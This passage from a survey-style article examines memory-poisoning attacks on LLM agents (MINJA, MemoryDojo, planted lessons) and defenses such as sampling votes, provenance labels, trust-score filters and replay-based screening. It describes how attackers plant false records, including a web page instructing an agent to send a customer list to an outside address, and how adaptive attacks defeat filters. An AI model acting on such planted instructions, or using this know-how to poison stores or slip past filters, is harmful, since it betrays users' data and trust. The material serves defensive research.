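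Retrieval also explains why another attack, MINJA, worked less well in a later test than its developers reported. In MINJA, an ordinary user plants false records just by asking the agent questions. Its developers reported planting records in over 95% of attempts and changing later answers in over 70% on most datasets. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. The table shows how often the attacker got questions about one patient to return another patient's data.

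| Store before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | up to 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | up to 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | up to 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to make the attack fail most of the time. Two of them concerned the same patient and resembled the later question more closely than the false records did, so they took up places in the prompt. The attacker sent two poisoned questions in the first two rows and four in the others. Doubling the number made little difference by itself, but retrieving more records helped the attacker. In the last row, the store held six genuine and four false records, so the agent retrieved all ten.

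Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be even harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but that depends on which patients the records are about. Records about other patients do not compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval, and the agent's memory may contain no genuine records about a patient nobody has asked about before. The experiment also used only one pair of patients, with 50 wordings of the attack.

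An agent that has acted on a false entry may write the falsehood down again. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to trace this. An agent works through up to 60 sessions of tasks such as handling email, booking travel and making bank payments. The attacker's only action is to insert false content into a single tool result. An attack counts as a success only if the agent does what the attacker wants in a later session, when the original tool result is gone and only the agent's memory can pass the content on.

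Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In persistence, the agent retrieves the original false entry, while in propagation it retrieves a newer entry that repeats the falsehood. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves after each session, so a new copy arises only if the falsehood appears in the agent's actions, in its messages or in what it observes as a result. A budget that counts the attacker's changes would include only one change here, however many copies the agent makes.

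The benchmark has 155 sequences of sessions and covers five memory systems, which store experience in forms such as extracted facts, linked notes and graphs. Yang and colleagues found all five vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the false content to a particular memory system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. In 31 of the sequences, the agent's memory first fills with an average of 48 earlier conversations, compared with six records in the hospital test.

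### Agents that ignore their experience

A false lesson does no harm if the agent ignores it, and agents often do. In the hospital test, Llama stored nearly all the false records. However, it never acted on them when its store already held six genuine records and it retrieved at most three records per question. GPT-4o-mini did not give the answer the false records supported in 38% of cases, even when its store contained only false records. In MPBench, an average of 17% of the entries OpenClaw stored affected its later behavior, compared with 65% for Hermes.

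Ignoring past experience protects an agent only to the extent that it also keeps the agent from learning. OpenClaw's rate is low partly because it seldom looks at its memory, and useful lessons there would presumably have just as little effect. Llama failed to learn from a full record of its attempts on Banking77, so a false record would also have had limited influence. As the semantic bandits show, an agent that ignores the evidence can still be wrong because it follows a misleading name instead.

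RSE-Bench includes an extreme case of an agent that only appeared robust. ACE practiced with GPT-5.2 on SkillFlow, a set of office and technical tasks. In one run, its skill store ended up empty under three of the four kinds of error because the selection step chose the initial version. Its test scores looked at least as good as after clean practice, but only because it had learned nothing. A test of resistance to poisoning therefore has to measure both how much the agent gains from clean experience and how much it loses from false experience.

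Some agents rely heavily on what they have stored. In one spreadsheet run, ACE cited a single rule in 75 of 80 test tasks. One clause of the rule was useful, but the other came from distracting material in the agent's practice workbooks, so deleting the rule would have removed good advice along with the bad. The agent still solved 56 of those 75 tasks.

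## Defenses for agents that store and reuse experience

The regret bounds for robust bandit algorithms depend on the budget C, the total size of the adversary's changes. Changes to a text record have no natural size. Replacing "works" with "fails" in "the old template works for reports" reverses the lesson, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. C therefore has no direct equivalent in an experience store, so these bounds don't carry over.

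The two substitutes so far are counting the false records, however long or damaging each is, and measuring distance in meaning. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines retrieved passages in a way that limits how far poisoned ones can move the result by the second measure. This limits the harm only loosely, because two sentences with opposite advice can be close by that measure.

The defenses still resemble ideas from bandit theory. In the table, "analogy" means the bandit idea seems to fit, but nobody has shown that it protects an experience store.

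| What the defense does | Closest bandit principle | What that principle assumes | Does this hold for text records? | Evidence on stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the influence of one record | Trimmed means | False rewards are a small share of those averaged | Only if the attacker can't fill the retrieved set | Tested under attack |
| Keeps testing rejected options | BARBAR never drops an arm | Any arm can be played again | Only for tasks that recur | Analogy |
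| Discounts old evidence | BARBAR starts each epoch with new data | New rewards are plentiful and mostly true | Rarely | Analogy |
| Verifies outcomes | Checking some rewards at a trusted source | The check reveals the true reward | Where a reliable test exists, but a true outcome can still produce a false lesson | Tested without an attacker |
| Tracks where a record came from | Relying only on checked rewards | The adversary can't alter those rewards | For a record's origin, but not for its truth | Tested under attack |
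| Repairs or blocks records at retrieval | Giving uncertain observations less weight | A formula gives the right weight | No, a model has to estimate the risk | Tested under attack, but the link to bandits is an analogy |

### Limiting the influence of one record

An agent is deciding whether to use a script to clean a spreadsheet. It retrieves ten records of earlier attempts, each with a score out of 100. Eight are genuine, with scores of 20, 25, 30, 30, 30, 35, 35 and 35, an average of 30. The other two are false, with scores of 100. Another script is known to average 40, so the agent should choose that one.

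The plain mean of the ten scores is 44, which makes the worse script look better. A trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest scores gives 32.5. A majority vote on whether the script beats 40 goes eight to two against it. Both robust methods lead to the right choice.

If the attacker words six false records to closely match the agent's request, those records take six of the ten places. The other four go to genuine records with scores of 25, 30, 30 and 35.

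| Retrieved records | Mean | Trimmed mean | Votes that the script beats 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 genuine, 2 false | 44 | 32.5 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 genuine, 6 false | 72 | 77.5 | 6 of 10 |

All three methods now favor the worse script, and trimming makes the error larger. An attacker can cause this without controlling most of the store, as the MemoryGraft experiment showed.

As with clicks, trimming doesn't help if the records contain only "success" or "failure". A vote can fail too, because if three of the eight genuine attempts succeeded, adding two false successes produces a five-to-five tie.

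A language model reads its records together instead of averaging them, so one persuasive record can outweigh the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes splitting the retrieved passages into groups, generating an answer from each group and then combining the answers. Because the groups don't overlap, a false passage can affect only its own group's answer. But an attacker who keeps adding false records can eventually place one in every group.

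Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, uses random samples instead. The agent retrieves $m$ candidate records, draws $k$ of them at random, and answers from those alone. It repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If $t$ of the candidates are false, a sample contains no false record with probability

$$p=\binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

With 20 candidates, one of them false, and five records per sample, $p$ is 0.75. The attacker wins a vote of five samples only if at least three contain the false record, which has probability

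$$10(0.25)^3(0.75)^2+5(0.25)^4(0.75)+(0.25)^5=0.104.$$

The attack therefore succeeds at most 10.4% of the time, provided that a sample without false records never produces the attacker's answer. In 450 trials on simulated company knowledge bases, it succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93–100% without a defense. For agent memory, this bound is the closest equivalent to a robust bandit guarantee, with the number of false records in place of C.

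The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of false records grows. By the same formula, the limit is 40% with two false records among the 20 and 68% with three. In the spreadsheet example, with two false records among ten, it is 92%. Drawing only one record per sample would lower this to 6%, but the agent could then no longer combine lessons from several attempts. Sampling also reduced accuracy on clean questions from 90% to 85%, and it requires the model to answer every question five times.

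The vote has to compare the meaning of the answers, not their wording. Suppose three samples give the correct answer in three different phrasings and two give the same false sentence. If only identical texts are counted together, the false answer wins with two votes, against one for each correct phrasing. Sharma uses a second language model to group the answers by what they claim, so the guarantee also depends on that model grouping them correctly.

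### Retesting rejected lessons and forgetting old ones

An agent could follow BARBAR's example by occasionally attempting a task without its stored lesson, or with a lesson it had rejected.

A forecasting agent built by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, does part of this. It estimates the probabilities of real events, such as the result of a football game, and attempts every task twice, once with guidance from stored experience and once without. When the outcome is known, it adjusts the weight $w$ of each experience it used:

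$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+(\text{error without experience}-\text{error with experience}).$$

The error is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcomes. The agent ranks experiences by weight times similarity to the task and ignores any that score below 0.3.

The agent therefore never stops testing the option of ignoring its memory, but it can stop testing an individual experience. An experience with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.6. If guidance that includes it raises the error by 0.2 in each of three tasks, its weight falls to 0.4 and its score to 0.24. The agent then no longer retrieves it for such tasks, so those tasks can't restore its weight, just as arm elimination can't recover a dropped arm. The agent applies the same adjustment to every experience behind a piece of guidance, so a false experience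 can gain weight because the others helped.

Over ten weeks and 500 tasks, experience reduced the average error of an agent running GPT-4.1-mini from 0.19 to 0.14. With all weights fixed, the error was 0.17. With GPT-5-mini, the error fell only from 0.16 to 0.15. Weighting helped the agents learn, but Zhang and colleagues did not include an attacker, so they did not test whether it protects against poisoning.

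Discounting records by age is simpler, and Sunil and colleagues' defense does this by lowering a record's trust score over time. The analogy with BARBAR is weak here because BARBAR can forget old rewards and gather thousands of new ones in the next epoch, whereas an agent may have tried a useful method only once. A false lesson can also remain influential despite the discount if the agent repeats it in a new record, which carries a new date.

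Some true records go out of date suddenly. *TRACE* (2026) uses the example of a booking confirmation, which is still authentic after someone cancels the booking. *TRACE* gives each record a validity period and links it to later events that end that period. This handles outdated facts better than gradual decay does, but the system has to detect the later event.

Deleting a false record may not undo its effects either. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, finds that no method yet guarantees that a deleted entry's influence is gone. It also notes that current defenses typically check an entry only when the agent writes it, and it recommends database safeguards such as version history, expiry dates and rollback to an earlier state.

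### Checking a lesson before storing it

A bandit learner with access to a trusted source needs to check only on the order of $\log T$ rewards to resist any attack. An agent can also check some outcomes, for instance by running a program's tests. But unlike a bandit learner, which needs only the reward, an agent also draws a lesson from it, and that lesson can rest on a wrong explanation even when the outcome is correct.

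Live-Evo tests each lesson before storing it. After each batch of tasks, it writes a candidate lesson for each of the 30% with the worst results. It then attempts the task again with that lesson and stores the lesson only if the error falls by at least 0.05. In the experiments with mismatched outcomes, agents wrote rules to explain failures that had never happened. A second attempt might have exposed some of those rules, because there was no real failure for them to fix.

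The check covers only the task that produced the lesson. A lesson that suits one football game may mislead the agent about the next, and an attacker could write a lesson that helps on the tested task but does harm on others. The check also requires a true outcome to compare with. How much the check contributes is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of removing four other parts of their system but not this one.

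The paper acknowledges that its method depends on frequent, detailed feedback, which many tasks don't provide, and that it is slow to accept lessons with subtle benefits. A lesson that lowered the error by 0.03 on every task would never enter the store.

### Tracking where a record came from

The simplest form of provenance is a digital signature. In Sharma's system, a server signs every record that the agent writes, and the agent ignores records without a valid signature. For attacks that insert records directly into the database, this reduced the success rate from 93–100% to 0%. Signatures don't stop an attacker who gets the agent to write a false record, because the server signs that record too. Sharma relies on random sampling for those cases. When the attacker could only ask the agent questions, signatures and sampling together reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

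A more ambitious approach is to label each record with its source and use that label to limit what the agent may do based on the record. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry so it persists across sessions. But agents rewrite what they read, which can obscure the source. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to send the customer list to an address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarizes the page, and weeks later the summary looks like the agent's own idea. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat the false content, or plant several copies that seem to confirm one another.

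Louck's system, TMA-NM, sets a record's authority when the agent writes it, based on the channel the content came through. Anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, including the agent's own summary and the output of a tool that received untrusted input. If an untrusted record supplies an important detail, such as the recipient of a payment, the agent may act on it only if two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action.

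In tests with eight language models, attacks that disguised the origin of a record succeeded up to 68% of the time against earlier defenses and never against TMA-NM. TMA-NM also blocked no legitimate tasks in the benchmark. Louck then used a computer to check every reachable state of a small formal model and found no way for an untrusted record to trigger a serious action without approval.

The guarantee depends on correct labels and covers only consequential actions such as payments, changed settings and sent data, so an untrusted record can still bias an answer. The larger gap for stored experience is that a trustworthy source can be wrong. If the system matches a test result to the wrong attempt, the result still arrives through a trusted channel and gets a trusted label. *TRACE* notes more generally that a provenance check links a statement to its source but doesn't prove the statement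 true.

Strict labels could also limit agents more in practice than in the benchmark. Agents get much of their information from web pages, files and emails, and according to the survey, treating everything derived from such material as untrusted could prevent much of their useful work.

### Filtering by content and trust score

Ordinary filters classify a record by its text. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to catch malicious instructions in an agent's input. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 68% of memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks that contained conspicuous signals, such as commands to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past successes. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks didn't help. Another filter, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless inputs.

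Filters can also be in the wrong place. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran 40 attacks on the Hermes agent's process for learning from its own experience, and the agent's built-in security scanner blocked only one of them.

Trust scores are meant to be more flexible. In the January 2026 tests by Sunil and colleagues, a model rated each candidate record for the hospital agent from 0 to 1, based on factors such as whether its code was safe and relevant. The rating also used the correct answers from the dataset, which a real hospital system wouldn't have. With GPT-4o-mini, the defense rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored no poisoned records but also learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. The scores reflected how plausible a record seemed to the model, and the attacker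 had written plausible records. All 82 accepted records had the maximum score of 1, so a second filter at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, published a two-stage defense in July 2026, called AM-Sentry. It screens records for an email assistant both before storing them and when retrieving them. In the middle one of its three storage policies, a language model fills in four scores between 0 and 1, and a record enters the store if

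$$0.6\,(\text{utility})+0.4\,(\text{trust})>0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{type}\times(1-\text{origin})<0.6.$$

An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from such an email gets a risk of 0.8 and is rejected. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so if a stranger writes that a colleague has a new email address, the risk is 0.08. As long as the model rates the address as essential, the record passes even with a trust score of zero. Torres and colleagues use this same attack to illustrate the threat.

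Under the strictest policy, one model answers seven questions about each record, and a second model checks for signs that the first model was manipulated. Used alone, this policy let through 15% of poisoned records with three of the four language models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Combined with the screen at retrieval, it reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behavior from about 60% to below 12% on average, and to 20% with Llama.

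The filter reduced usefulness only slightly. For one agent that Torres and colleagues report in detail, a score for how closely its answers matched the correct ones fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test measured how well the agent remembered facts from a simulated working week and used its tools. It provides little evidence about whether the filter would discard useful lessons, which are often written as instructions and so resemble the content it flags as risky.

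### Replaying a task to find out whether a record does harm

A filter that reads a record can only guess at its effect. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, a paper from November 2026, measure the effect and train a predictor on the results:

1. They take an experience that an agent is about to use and have a language model turn its instructions into neutral statements. "Export the invoices first" might become "the earlier attempt exported the invoices".
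2. They restore the task to the moment before the agent used the experience and run it twice, once with the original text and once with the neutral version. Everything else stays the same.
3. If an attack succeeds only with the original, they label the experience an attack risk. If the agent completes its task only with the neutral version, they label it a task risk.
4. They run three such pairs and take the majority result for each label, leaving out runs whose outcome is unclear.

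Replaying a task shows what would have happened otherwise, which a bandit learner never observes. But replay works only if the task can be restored exactly and its outcome can be judged correctly.

Replaying every task during use would take too long, so ExpGuard uses the labels to train a neural network that predicts both risks from the experience, the history behind it and the current task. When the agent retrieves an experience with a high predicted risk, a language model rewrites it and the network assesses it again. After three failed rewrites, ExpGuard withholds the experience from the agent. In one test, the agent had to reconcile invoices without sending them to outsiders, and a poisoned experience included an instruction to export them to an external address first. ExpGuard removed that step and kept the useful advice.

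Chen and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks with three kinds of attack. The table averages the nine combinations.

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 31% | 0 s |
| PIGuard (text filter) | 40% | 44% | 0.7 s |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard (rules and detectors) | 36% | 45% | 1.7 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor, with rewriting | 27% | 57% | 24.3 s |
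| A-MemGuard (compares related memories) | 20% | 60% | 13.2 s |
| ExpGuard | 15% | 66% | 9.7 s |

ExpGuard had the lowest attack success and the highest completion rate in all nine combinations. The comparison with the auditor is the most informative because both used the same rewriting method but chose what to rewrite differently. The added time does not include the replays needed for training.

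All these completion rates come from agents under attack. Without figures for clean experience, we can't tell how much useful guidance ExpGuard removes when nobody is attacking. For agents that depend heavily on stored guidance, a filter that blocks too much can lower task completion more than the attack does. With ExpGuard's risk threshold at zero, the system withholds every retrieved experience and no attack succeeds, but the agent completes only 11–13% of its tasks, compared with 31% when it uses poisoned experience and has no defense. At thresholds chosen on separate data, it completes 64–67%.

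ExpGuard may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, because it was trained on replays from the same sets of tasks used to test it. It checks experiences only when an agent explicitly retrieves them, so it would miss the memory that Hermes loads at the start of every session unless someone added another check there.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Torres and colleagues state that their attackers didn't know about AM-Sentry and didn't try to get around it. Chen and colleagues report no such attempt against ExpGuard either. AT-DPT's advantage largely disappeared when its attackers could adapt, so the low rates for both defenses may be too optimistic.

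*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested instructions that tell a model not to save suspicious content. An optimization program had refined these instructions against evasive attacks. With them in place, 6.2% of attacks got false content into memory with Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4% with DeepSeek-v4. When the attack program could use the defended prompt to adapt its text, the rates rose to 64.6% and 21.8%.

Sharma argues that a filter that judges records only by their content cannot guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant record that contains a false claim. The proof covers filters that admit any text sufficiently close to the question. It would not apply to a filter that rejects everything, but such a filter would make the store useless.

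Defenses that ignore a record's wording give an adaptive attacker less to exploit. Louck tested TMA-NM against attackers who knew how it works and added forged confirmations to their text. They never succeeded, because the system doesn't base a record's authority on statements in the record itself. Sharma's sampling bound also holds whatever the false records contain, as long as their number is limited. An attacker has to get several false records among the candidates to defeat it.
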